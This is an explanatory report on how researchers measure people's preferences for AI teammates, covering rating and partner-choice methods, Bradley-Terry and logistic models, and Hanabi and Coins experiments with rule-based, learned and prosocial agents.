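# Measuring what people want from AI teammates: experiments, confounds and findings

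## What it means to prefer an AI teammate, and how a preference is measured

An AI teammate, or collaborative agent, is an AI agent that takes its own actions toward a goal it shares with a person. It may be the second player in a computer game, a drone that searches one half of a field while a rescuer searches the other, or a program that drafts part of a document while its user drafts the rest. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of such teams from 2015 to 2025 and found that they examined performance most often, ahead of trust.

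Two agents can earn a team the same score while people strongly prefer one of them, so performance alone does not measure preference. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, built a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets for a joint score. With few targets on the screen, two of their agents produced nearly equal team scores, yet 82% of the people who played with both chose the one that avoided targets the person was already chasing. Such preferences matter because people can often decline to use a system. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, treat the choice of a partner in a game as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system. They also warn that an agent people like may still have the wrong aims.

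To prefer an AI teammate is to prefer it to an alternative, which can be another agent, a human partner or working alone. Someone may prefer agent A to agent B but would rather work alone than with either. People also differ in how much they like teamwork of any kind, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) reprints items from one of them, such as "I prefer to work on a team rather than individual tasks", which people answer on a seven-point scale. These scores measure how much a person likes teamwork in general, so they don't show whether that person would prefer a particular agent.

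### Teammates and advisers

Much of the research on people and AI concerns advisers. An adviser suggests a diagnosis, a forecast or a chess move, and a person accepts or rejects it. A person who spots a bad suggestion loses little more than the time it takes to read. A teammate acts without waiting for approval, and its actions change what is left for the person to do. In a game, the agent may grab the target its partner was about to reach. In an office, it may send an email its user meant to reword. An adviser can't annoy people in this way, so researchers need to test whether findings about when people follow advice also apply to teammates.

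The literature uses the word "teammate" more loosely. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, found no consistent definition of a human-AI team. One definition they quote covers any group of people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to finish a task, which would include many advisers. A narrower one, from an earlier review, requires the machine to have high agency, to depend on its human partners as they depend on it, and to communicate and convey its intentions. The narrower definition is awkward for experiments on preference because it requires a teammate to communicate, and how much a teammate should communicate is one of the things researchers want to find out. A silent agent that acts toward a shared goal therefore counts as a teammate in this report.

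Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that the social elements of all-human teams are also central to teams that mix people and AI. If they are right, people will judge an AI teammate partly as they judge a colleague, and performance scores will leave out much of that judgment.

### Asking people and watching them choose

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, in a rating or an answer with no consequence. A revealed preference is what a person chooses when the choice has consequences, as when they pick a partner for the next paid round. The two can differ because people flatter, guess or do not know how to say what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written prompts with choices as ways to tell an AI what one wants. As few as two choices had the same predictive value as a prompt. Participants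 also misjudged the two approaches and often picked the less accurate one. The experiment was about instructing an AI rather than choosing a partner, but people who struggle to put their preferences into a prompt may well struggle with a questionnaire about teammates.

Most experimenters ask people anyway, because it is quick. They usually use Likert ratings, in which participants rate their agreement with a statement on a numbered scale, usually of five or seven points. Each item takes seconds, so an experimenter can cover many qualities and look for the reasons behind a liking. Mayer and colleagues used eight statements, among them "The bot was fun to play with". However, two people who feel the same way may give different ratings, and the step from 3 to 4 may not mean as much as the step from 6 to 7. Participants who guess what the experimenter hopes to find can also give that answer without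 losing anything, which is the simplest form of a demand effect.

A forced choice makes the participant pick one of two agents, with no neutral answer. This removes differences in how people use a rating scale and produces a simple count, but it also loses information. A person who finds the agents equal must still pick one, perhaps the one they met last, and a person who detests both looks the same in the data as a person who enjoys both. For this reason, many experimenters collect ratings alongside the choice. McKee and colleagues combined features of both methods in two of their studies by letting participants mark, on a five-point scale, which of two agents they preferred and how strongly.

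A forced choice still yields only a stated preference if the choice has no consequences. In a third study, McKee and colleagues added a consequence by having participants play one paid round with an agent and then decide whether to play another with the same agent or alone. This method, called partner choice, comes from evolutionary biology and behavioural economics. It weakens the demand effect because pleasing the experimenter may cost the participant money.

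It also needs more participants. Each person in that study gave a single yes or no, and McKee and colleagues recruited 301 people for it, against about 100 for each of the other two. The money at stake also affects the choice. If an irritating agent earns its partner an extra two dollars a round, a person who keeps it has shown that they will put up with the irritation for two dollars, not that they like the agent. The same person might have left if the stake had been ten cents. A revealed preference therefore means little unless we know how much money was at stake and what the alternative was.

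In a survey scenario, participants read a description of an agent, such as an assistant that rebooks cancelled flights without asking, and say whether they would want it. Because this needs no working agent, researchers can reach thousands of people and ask about jobs too dangerous or too long for a laboratory, or about agents that nobody has built. But respondents judge the agent they imagine, and two people may imagine quite different ones. Small changes in wording can also shift the answers. For example, some respondents may assume that an assistant that acts "without asking" also acts without telling them. People who have never worked with such an agent may also not know what would bother them about it.

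### One agent each, or several

Experimenters must also decide how many agents each participant meets. Suppose a researcher wants to compare two delivery-planning agents, one that asks before changing a route and one that changes it immediately.

In a within-participant design, 60 people each plan one day's deliveries with the asking agent and another day's with the acting agent, and then say which they prefer. The researcher compares each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, so it does not matter that some people rate generously and others harshly. Half of the participants start with the asking agent and half with the acting agent, so that practice and fatigue affect both agents about equally. This is called counterbalancing. The weakness of the design is that participants who have seen both agents can guess what the study is about, and may come to care about a difference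 they would not have noticed in ordinary use.

In a between-participant design, the researcher recruits 120 people, gives each of two groups a different agent, and compares the groups' average ratings. Participants don't learn that another version exists, so their position is closer to that of an employee whose company has bought one system. But the groups may differ by chance in patience or skill, so the researcher needs more people to detect the same effect. Participants also can't say which agent they prefer, because they have worked with only one. They can rate it, or choose between keeping it and working without it.

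Many studies mix the two. Mayer and colleagues had five agents, which make ten pairs, too many for one sitting, so they gave each participant only two of the agents. The analysis included 287 people, or fewer than 30 per pair on average, and samples that small need a method that pools evidence across pairs.

### From choices to numbers

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players and sports teams from the results of their matches. It assigns each agent X a utility, $U_X$, a number for how attractive the agent is. The log odds of choosing X over Y equal the difference of their utilities:

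$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = U_X - U_Y$$

The odds are the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other, so if 75% of people choose X, the odds are 3 to 1. When the utilities are equal, their difference is zero, the odds are 1 to 1, and people choose each agent half the time.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that if people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. This strong assumption lets researchers estimate preferences for pairs with little data. It fails if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as they might when each agent has a fault that shows up only beside a particular rival. The model's utilities also have no natural zero, since adding five to all of them leaves every prediction the same. The top-ranked agent can therefore be one that most people would rather work without,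 unless "work alone" was one of the options.

A ranking does not explain itself. To find out what makes an agent attractive, researchers write its utility as a weighted sum of features, such as its score or how often it got in the person's way. The model then becomes a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(X_1 - Y_1) + \dots + \beta_n(X_n - Y_n)$$

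$X_1$ and $Y_1$ are the two agents' values on the first feature, and $\beta_1$ is the weight of that feature in people's choices. $\beta_0$ measures any preference for the agent that came first, regardless of its features.

Papers often report such a weight as an odds ratio, $e^{\beta}$, which is the factor by which the odds of a choice change when a predictor rises by one unit. In an invented experiment, participants rate how considerate each agent was, and the weight on that rating is 0.69. The odds ratio is then $e^{0.69}$, or about 2. If two agents are otherwise equal and X scores one point higher, the odds of choosing X rise from 1 to 1 (even) to 2 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 67%. A lead of two points gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Doubling the odds does not double the probability. If X was already the favourite at 9 to 1, one more point makes the odds 18 to 1 but raises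 the probability only from 90% to 95%. When the odds ratio is below 1, each extra unit lowers the odds, so a ratio of 0.8 cuts them by a fifth per unit.

The size of an odds ratio depends on its unit, so the units matter when comparing two of them. In the same invented experiment, the odds ratio is 2 for considerateness and 1.1 for each point scored in the game. Ten points, a small lead in many games, multiply the odds by 1.1 ten times, or by about 2.6, which is more than the 2 for considerateness.

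A large odds ratio does not prove a cause. Participants may call an agent considerate because they enjoyed it for some other reason. Comparing two agents that differ only in how considerately they behave is a surer way to learn whether that behaviour matters.

### Autonomy, communication and control

Experimenters building such pairs can easily confuse three features of an agent. Autonomy is how much the agent decides and does without being asked or getting approval. Communication is what it tells its partner, and when. Control is the person's power to set, approve, change or stop what it does. Suppose an agent manages a calendar and moves meetings on its own. Sending the user a note about each move changes communication, and giving the user a button to undo it changes control, but neither changes the agent's autonomy. An experimenter who compares a silent agent that has no undo button with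 one that sends frequent messages and asks before acting has changed all three features, and cannot know which of them people responded to.

Some overlap is unavoidable, since a request for approval is a message, a limit on the AI's autonomy and a grant of control to the person. Control also varies in who sets the level of automation and how finely the person must specify the work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates adaptive automation, in which the system sets how much it does, from adaptable automation, in which the person sets it. It cites a review in which people generally preferred the adaptable kind, though on a limited body of research. The person may have to specify every parameter, choose from a menu of preset "plays", or give only a goal. More control can mean more work, and a busy operator may have no time to use it.

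Engineers drew up scales of automation long before today's AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale in their study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, considered a single scale insufficient and split a task into four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each part can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may gather data entirely by itself and leave every decision to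 its operator.

Critics object that such scales fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. According to the National Academies, defenders reply that the levels can shift during a task and that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. Experimenters still use the old scale. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant worked with agents at levels 1, 4, 5 and 7, called manual, advice, consent and veto. An adviser starts to become a teammate roughly at the step from advice to consent. The scale is flawed for studying preferences, though, because its levels do not all measure the same thing. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the computer reports what it has done always, on request or when it decides to. Someone who prefers level 7 to level 9 may therefore want more communication and have no objection to how much the agent does alone.

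## Hanabi: rating rule-based and trained partners in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. In the two-player version, the pair tries to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. The pair starts with eight hints and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. Playing a card that fits no stack loses the pair a life, and the game ends when they lose a third. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25.

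Hanabi players may not talk or gesture about the cards, so a person can judge an AI teammate only by its moves. This helps experimenters, because in most joint work people may also like an agent for its polite wording or its explanations, and it is then hard to separate their response to these from their response to what it does. However, experimenters can't use Hanabi to learn how much an agent should say or how much control people want over it, because the rules fix both.

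Hints often mean more than their literal content. If two players only name the colour of cards that are ready to play, "green" also means "play this one". Players call such an understanding a convention. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves (self-play) also develop conventions, which human partners and separately trained agents don't know. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), pairs of learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero.

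### SmartBot against Other-Play

By 2021, the best learned agents scored higher when playing with copies of themselves than the best hand-written program did. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, expected people to do better with a learned agent and to prefer it. They tested 29 adults with two agents, SmartBot and Other-Play. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, trying moves and adjusting to the points they earned, with a training method meant to prevent private conventions. Each participant played a practice game and then three games with each agent, in counterbalanced order, without knowing which was which.

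The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a sample of 29 can't show that they were equal. Participants clearly favoured SmartBot on all seven positively worded comparisons, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood. They split only on which agent demanded more mental effort, and some who found Other-Play undemanding had given up on it. After Other-Play failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is".

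Some participants even preferred the agent they had scored lower with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the most extreme answer in favour of SmartBot. Over three games with each agent, they scored totals of 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35, respectively, with SmartBot, even though two of them played with Other-Play first, when they had less practice. But they had little money at stake, since everyone received $10 and only the top scorer got another $50.

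The 19 participants who rated their experience above 5 out of 7 judged Other-Play more harshly than the other 10 did. The gap was more than a standard deviation on most of the questions where the groups differed. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, and that this fails when a partner's moves fit no pattern they know.

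The comparison between rule-based and learned agents has a serious confound, because participants may have liked SmartBot's familiar conventions and not cared whether they were programmed or learned. Many players already know the conventions SmartBot uses. Other-Play's training assumes a partner trained the same way, and it does not always prevent private conventions. Some versions of the agent hint a colour to make the partner discard the fifth card, which a person could discover only by long observation.

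### Eight agents and 241 people

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with eight agents and 241 people. Three of the agents followed rules: SmartBot; HolmesBot, which will sacrifice lives; and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The study used Other-Play again, along with Any-Play, another learned agent, whose training adds a reward for diversity. The other three were versions of an off-belief agent, which learns to read hints literally or almost literally.

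After a quiz on the rules, each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, knowing them only as the first and second bot. The first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score, up to $30 in total. A partner that raised the average from 10 to 20 earned the participant an extra $10, far more than most people could expect to gain from a good score in 2021.

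After each block, participants rated eight statements on seven-point scales. The researchers summed six of the answers into a "teamwork rating". They report its range as 0 to 35, although six seven-point answers span 36 points. The six statements cover good teamwork, understanding the bot's intentions, being understood by it, trust, predictability and how well the team would do in future. Half are about understanding or prediction, so a bot that is easy to understand and predict gains on the rating almost by definition. None covers whether the participant would like to play with the bot again. Participants said at the end which of their two bots they preferred, but the main analysis uses the teamwork rating. The rating is also a stated preference, since payment depended on the game score and nothing depended on the rating.

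Participants could also press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" at any time. They knew that pressing it would not change the partner's behaviour. The researchers deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves, which limits the demand effect.

One flaw in the design is that the study added HolmesBot, Other-Play and the most advanced off-belief agent late. Fewer people played with them, and those people may have differed from the earlier recruits.

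### Off-belief agents and the case against learned partners

The off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, above those of the rule-based agents. People therefore do not prefer partners simply because they are rule-based, and the 2021 finding was about one learned agent. The learned agents differ mainly in how they interpret a partner's moves.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, set out to stop private conventions from forming. An ordinary self-play agent called SAD averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself, but only 2.5 with versions from other training runs. During off-belief training, the agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed player, $\pi_0$, had made them. It expects all future moves to follow $\pi_1$, the strategy it is learning. The value of a position to player $i$ is then

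$$\text{value}_i = \sum_{h} P(h \mid s_i, \pi_0)\, W(h, \pi_1)$$

Here $s_i$ is everything the player has seen so far, and the sum runs over every possible full history $h$ of the game, including hidden cards. $P(h \mid s_i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history, assuming $\pi_0$ made the past moves. $W(h, \pi_1)$ is the expected score from there on if both players follow $\pi_1$.

At level 1, $\pi_0$ plays at random. A random player's choice of hint reveals no intention, so "this card is green" means only that the card is green. The agent can still plan, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts it passes on.

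Hu and colleagues show the effect in a toy game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a lamp that Bob sees, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet. Self-play agents use the lamp, but in some training runs light comes to mean "dog" and in others "cat". When an Alice from one run meets a Bob from another, they gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the other half. Level-1 off-belief agents remove the barrier and reliably score 5 points, whichever run their partner comes from.

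Level 2 repeats the training with level 1 as $\pi_0$. The agent now interprets past moves as those of a sensible player who takes hints literally. If its partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner has seen a reason not to make it. Levels 3 and 4 each add another round of this inference. When paired with a bot trained to imitate human players, level 1 averaged 13.6 points, level 4 averaged 16.8 and Other-Play averaged 8.6. A game scored zero if the team lost all its lives.

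Later work supports the idea that off-belief agents are easier for people to read. In Hanabi, researchers can calculate exactly how often a play should fail if the player uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) did this for pairs of people on an online platform. The calculation predicted that 31.4% of their plays would fail, but only 5.3% did, a gap of about 26 percentage points. Off-belief agents playing with their own copies had a gap of 1.6 points at level 1, 12.4 at level 2 and 21.7 at level 5. A gap is evidence that partners' choices carry more than literal information, though a partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces one.

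Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared people and agents situation by situation in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*. The off-belief agents' average distance from the human pattern fell from 15.9 percentage points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. Where both people and agents use conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Experienced players use hints that point to a card other than the one touched, but none of the agents learned to. So from level 2 onwards, an off-belief agent treats most hints roughly as an experienced player would.

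This doesn't explain why people also liked level 1, which uses almost no conventions. The human games came from a community that teaches its conventions, but many of the 241 participants had never played Hanabi. A beginner may find a literal partner just as easy to follow as one that uses conventions.

A partner's style also affects how well people play. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents, chosen at random for each game. Judging by the literal content of the hints, people took similar risks with all three. But 34.4% of their plays failed with an agent that did not reason about intent, compared with 14.4% with one that chose hints to prompt a particular action. The difference persisted among people who had played with both. Nobody asked the participants which agent they preferred, but people are unlikely to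 prefer one whose hints lead them to make mistakes.

The 2025 results for the original pair are harder to interpret. Siu and colleagues call the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play comparable and say this agrees with the earlier study, although people in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. Elsewhere they say Other-Play and Any-Play were rated markedly lower than the other agents. If the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play were close, the mix of players is a likely reason. Two-thirds of the 2021 sample called themselves experienced, and those were the players who disliked Other-Play. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 players rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more out of 7.

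A newer experiment again found that people rated a rule-based agent well above a learned one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. On a six-point scale of perceived cooperativity, from one of two questionnaires the study validated, the person averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. After playing but before rating, students learned whether their partner had been a person or an AI. That may have affected the small gap between the person and Piers, but not the much larger one between the two AIs. Rainbow had trained with Piers, and agents that train with a single partner usually play badly with anyone else. Its low ratings are therefore not evidence against learned agents like those of Hu and colleagues.

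Training with a model of human play, like off-belief learning, can produce a partner that suits people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a contest in which 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. The winner had trained with a model built from 376 of one person's decisions. It averaged 16.5 points with the human players, 4 more than an off-belief entry. The contest measured scores, not preferences. In 2025, Siu and colleagues could not include agents trained on human games because the developers had not released them.

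*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides bots built from more than 100,000 human games as stand-ins for human players, and uses them to test other agents, including one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers can use these bots to measure how well an agent scores with human-like partners, but not what people would think of the agent as a partner.

### Which measures go with a high rating

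Siu and colleagues wanted to predict ratings from measures that need no human players, because training takes far more games than people could play. They had every pair of agents play 125 games in each seating order and measured each agent's behaviour. Three of the measures are the agent's average scores with a copy of itself (the self-play score), with versions from separate training runs of the same method, and with unrelated AIs.

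Entropy of actions measures how varied an agent's moves are. A player can play or discard any of five cards, or name any of five colours or five numbers, which makes 20 kinds of move. If $p(x)$ is the share of an agent's moves that are of kind $x$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$. It is zero for an agent that always makes the same kind of move and about 3.0 for one that uses all 20 equally. RandomBot had an entropy of 2.91, and the other agents had between 2.56 and 2.82. The researchers also calculated the entropy of pairs of moves, each made up of a partner's move followed by the agent's.

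Instantaneous coordination is how much a player's move reveals about the partner's next move. It is high if, for example, a hint about red nearly always leads the partner to play the newest card. Context independence is high when an agent uses the same move for the same kind of situation, whatever else is going on.

The remaining measures count good and bad moves. The bad moves are dominated moves, which leave the team worse off than some alternative whatever the partner does, such as discarding a card that the agent knows it could play or playing a card that it knows will not fit. The good move is playing a card that the agent knows will fit.

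The table shows the correlation between each measure and the teamwork rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Correlations marked "n.s." are not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score in the human's own games | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained versions (learned agents only) | – | 0.23 |
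| Score with unrelated AIs | 0.37 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Entropy of actions | −0.09 (n.s.) | 0.30 |
| Entropy of move-and-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Instantaneous coordination (fitted with a curve) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

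The correlations that include RandomBot are of little use. People dislike a partner that moves at random, so any measure on which RandomBot is extreme will correlate with the ratings. One correlation has the wrong sign, suggesting that people like partners that knowingly play bad cards. RandomBot rarely does this, but only because its games end before anyone has learned much about the cards.

Without RandomBot, every relation is weak. The game score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.20), and entropy accounts for about 9% (0.30). Ten more points in the game went with only two more points on the rating, even though participants earned money for the score. This doesn't prove that people care little about results, because a score also depends on the deck and on the person's own skill, and someone who has played badly may not blame the partner.

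Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores with other AIs predict a person's rating of it better than its scores with that person. For the self-play score, this holds only if RandomBot is included. Without it, the correlation with ratings is 0.17, below the 0.20 for the score in the person's own games. The correlation is 0.23 for the score with separately trained versions of the agent, but that score exists only for the five learned agents, so the comparison uses different sets of ratings.

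The result for unrelated AIs challenges common practice more, because developers often take success with unfamiliar AIs as a sign that an agent will suit people. Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest with unrelated AIs, at 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave them low ratings. The off-belief agents received high ratings despite scoring lower, between 12.5 and 14.8. However, these scores depend on which other agents are in the pool, so a different pool could have given a different result.

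The 0.33 for instantaneous coordination is not directly comparable with the other figures, because it comes from fitting an upside-down parabola instead of a straight line, and a parabola fits a handful of agents more easily. The researchers chose the parabola because they expected people to dislike both a partner that ignores them and one that focuses on the next move at the expense of longer plans. The off-belief agents do fall in the middle, with values from 0.16 to 0.33, between RandomBot at 0.02 and Any-Play and HolmesBot at about 0.45.

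The effects of these measures are hard to separate. With RandomBot excluded, HolmesBot has the lowest self-play score, the least varied moves, the highest instantaneous coordination and the most discards of playable cards. Its ratings therefore affect all of these correlations, and with only seven agents left, the data can't show which of these features people disliked. People may like variety in a partner, or the agents with varied moves may be the ones that play Hanabi well.

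### What one bad discard costs

The largest effect that Siu and colleagues report concerns discards of playable cards. They write that, with RandomBot excluded, a one-percentage-point increase in such discards causes a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating, or 26% of the scale. They get this figure from the slope of the regression line, −902.9 rating points per unit of frequency. One unit would mean discarding a playable card on every turn, so one percentage point corresponds to about 9 rating points.

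But the seven agents' frequencies differed by at most half a percentage point, from 0.000 for the level-4 off-belief agent to 0.005 for HolmesBot. Across that range, the line falls by about 4.5 rating points. The 9-point drop for a full percentage point extends the line to twice the range of the data.

The line extrapolates badly to RandomBot, which threw away playable cards on 4.1% of its turns. At that rate, the slope predicts a loss of 37 points, more than the entire scale. Including RandomBot in the data reduces the slope to about 2.5 points per percentage point. Neither line establishes a cause, because the agents differed in many other ways. The frequencies also come from games between AIs, so they may not match what the participants saw.

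Siu and colleagues compare the 9-point loss for each additional percentage point of bad discards with the 1.2-point gain for each additional percentage point of plays that are known to fit, and suggest that people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. But the 1.2 comes from data that include RandomBot, and without it the gain is 0.64. More importantly, the agents varied much more in good plays, which made up 6.7% to 13.1% of turns, than in bad discards. At 0.64 points per percentage point, the fitted line rises by about 4.1 points over that range, nearly as much as the 4.5 points it falls over the range of bad discards. The apparent difference in strength comes mostly from measuring a very rare event and a common one in the same unit.

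The "questionable move" button gives more direct evidence that people notice bad moves, because it records their reactions to the agent they were playing with. Of the clicks that followed a discard, 13% came after the agent discarded a card it knew was playable. Of the clicks that followed a play, 43% came after it played a card it knew would not fit. In games between AIs, every agent except RandomBot made each of these mistakes on about 1% of turns or less. If the mistakes were as rare with human partners, people objected to them far more often than to other moves. But Siu and colleagues compare the clicks only with mistake rates from games between AIs, and an agent may make more mistakes with a partner whose hints it misreads.

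Most of the plays and discards that participants marked were neither of these two kinds of blunder. Participants can see the agent's cards but the agent cannot, so a discard may look foolish to them even when the agent had no way of knowing better.

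## Coins: choosing to keep the agent or to play alone

In Coins, players have separate scores and one can gain by hurting the other, whereas Hanabi players share one score. McKee and colleagues (2022; revised journal version 2024) used Coins to test whether people favour an agent for how well it plays, how well it treats them or how many points they earn with it. In the last of their three studies, participants could also reject the agent and play alone, an option the Hanabi experiments did not offer. The agents were small and had learned only Coins.

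### The rules and the dilemma

Two players, say Red and Blue, move around a room of 11 by 11 squares for one minute. Red and blue coins appear at random in equal numbers, and a player collects a coin by stepping onto it. The collector gains the same amount whatever the coin's colour, but the colour determines what the other player gets.

| Coin collected | Study 1: collector | Study 1: other player | Studies 2 and 3: collector | Studies 2 and 3: other player |
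|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Suppose one red coin and one blue coin are on the floor. Under the rules of Study 1, if each player collects the coin of their own colour, each gains 1 point. If each collects the other's coin, each gains 1 point and loses 2, ending at −1. Red does best by taking both coins, which gives Red 2 points and Blue −2. The game is a social dilemma because a player gains a point from taking any coin, but two players who each follow their own interest finish worse than two who keep to their own colours.

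Studies 2 and 3 add 2 points to every payoff, because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. In the example, each player now gets 5 points by keeping to their own colour and 3 by swapping, so cooperation is still worth 2 points more to each. But selfishness does less damage to the pair, because taking a coin of the wrong colour now raises their combined score by 3 points, whereas in Study 1 it lowers it by 1.

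### Selfish or prosocial, steady or clumsy

The researchers trained their agents in self-play and varied two settings. One was the weight an agent gives to the other player's points. During training, each agent learned to maximise

$$U = r_{\text{self}}\cos\theta + r_{\text{other}}\sin\theta$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the two players' points. For a selfish agent $\theta$ is 0°, so only its own points count. For a prosocial agent $\theta$ is 45°, which gives both players' points equal weight. The selfish agents soon learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's colour alone. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they did learn to avoid the other player's.

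The other setting made an agent steady or clumsy. A steady agent makes every move it selects. A clumsy agent makes a random move instead half the time, so it collects fewer coins. A clumsy prosocial agent also avoids the wrong colour less reliably. Combining the two settings gives four agents.

McKee and colleagues expected the settings to affect two impressions, warmth and competence, that psychologists consider basic to how people judge one another. Warmth is the impression that someone's goals agree with one's own, and competence is the impression that they can achieve their goals. After playing with an agent, participants rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" it was on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the first two ratings to measure warmth and the other two to measure competence. Both settings had the expected effect. In Study 3, for example,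 prosocial agents averaged 3.14 for warmth and selfish ones 1.79, while steady agents averaged 3.75 for competence and clumsy ones 2.95.

The agents in Coins only move around a grid and can't greet or thank anyone, so warmth here has little to do with friendliness. In *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin had about 920 people rate others they knew, and found that morality and sociability formed separate dimensions. They argue that the usual notion of warmth combines the two. Coins tests something close to morality, so its results don't show that people want a chattier or more polite agent.

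### What predicted people's preferences

In Study 1, 101 people each played 12 rounds, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents a point. After every second round they marked which of the last two agents they preferred, so each person compared all six pairs. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people, using the new payoffs and paying 2 cents a point. Both studies measured stated preferences. In Study 3, each of 301 people played one round with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play another paid round with it or alone.

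In all three studies, people favoured the prosocial agents over the selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent over the steady selfish one. The researchers compared three predictors of a person's preference: their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence, the points they had scored with each agent, and which agents they had met.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of preference | Stated | Stated | Revealed |
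| Odds ratio per rating point of warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio per rating point of competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | not significant |
| Odds ratio per point scored | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| R², warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |
| R², points scored | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
| R², which agents | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
| AIC, warmth and competence | 1611.2 | 1510.4 | 356.2 |
| AIC, points scored | 1697.2 | 2049.4 | 390.5 |
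| AIC, which agents | 1661.9 | 1608.7 | 372.5 |

R² is roughly the share of the variation in preferences that a model accounts for. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, also measures fit but penalises a model for extra predictors, and lower values are better. Both can be compared only within a column. By either measure, people's impressions of the agents predicted their preferences best in every study.

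Warmth had a large effect on the choice to keep an agent. In Study 3, prosocial agents scored 1.35 points higher on warmth than selfish ones. At an odds ratio of 2.10 per point, that difference multiplies the odds of keeping an agent by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

The odds ratios for warmth and points scored are based on different units, so McKee and colleagues also put all the predictors into one model and measured each in standard deviations. In Study 2, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 5.56 for warmth and 1.50 for score. In Study 3, the figures were 2.27 and 1.47. Warmth mattered more than score in both studies, but by a much smaller margin in Study 3, when people had to choose.

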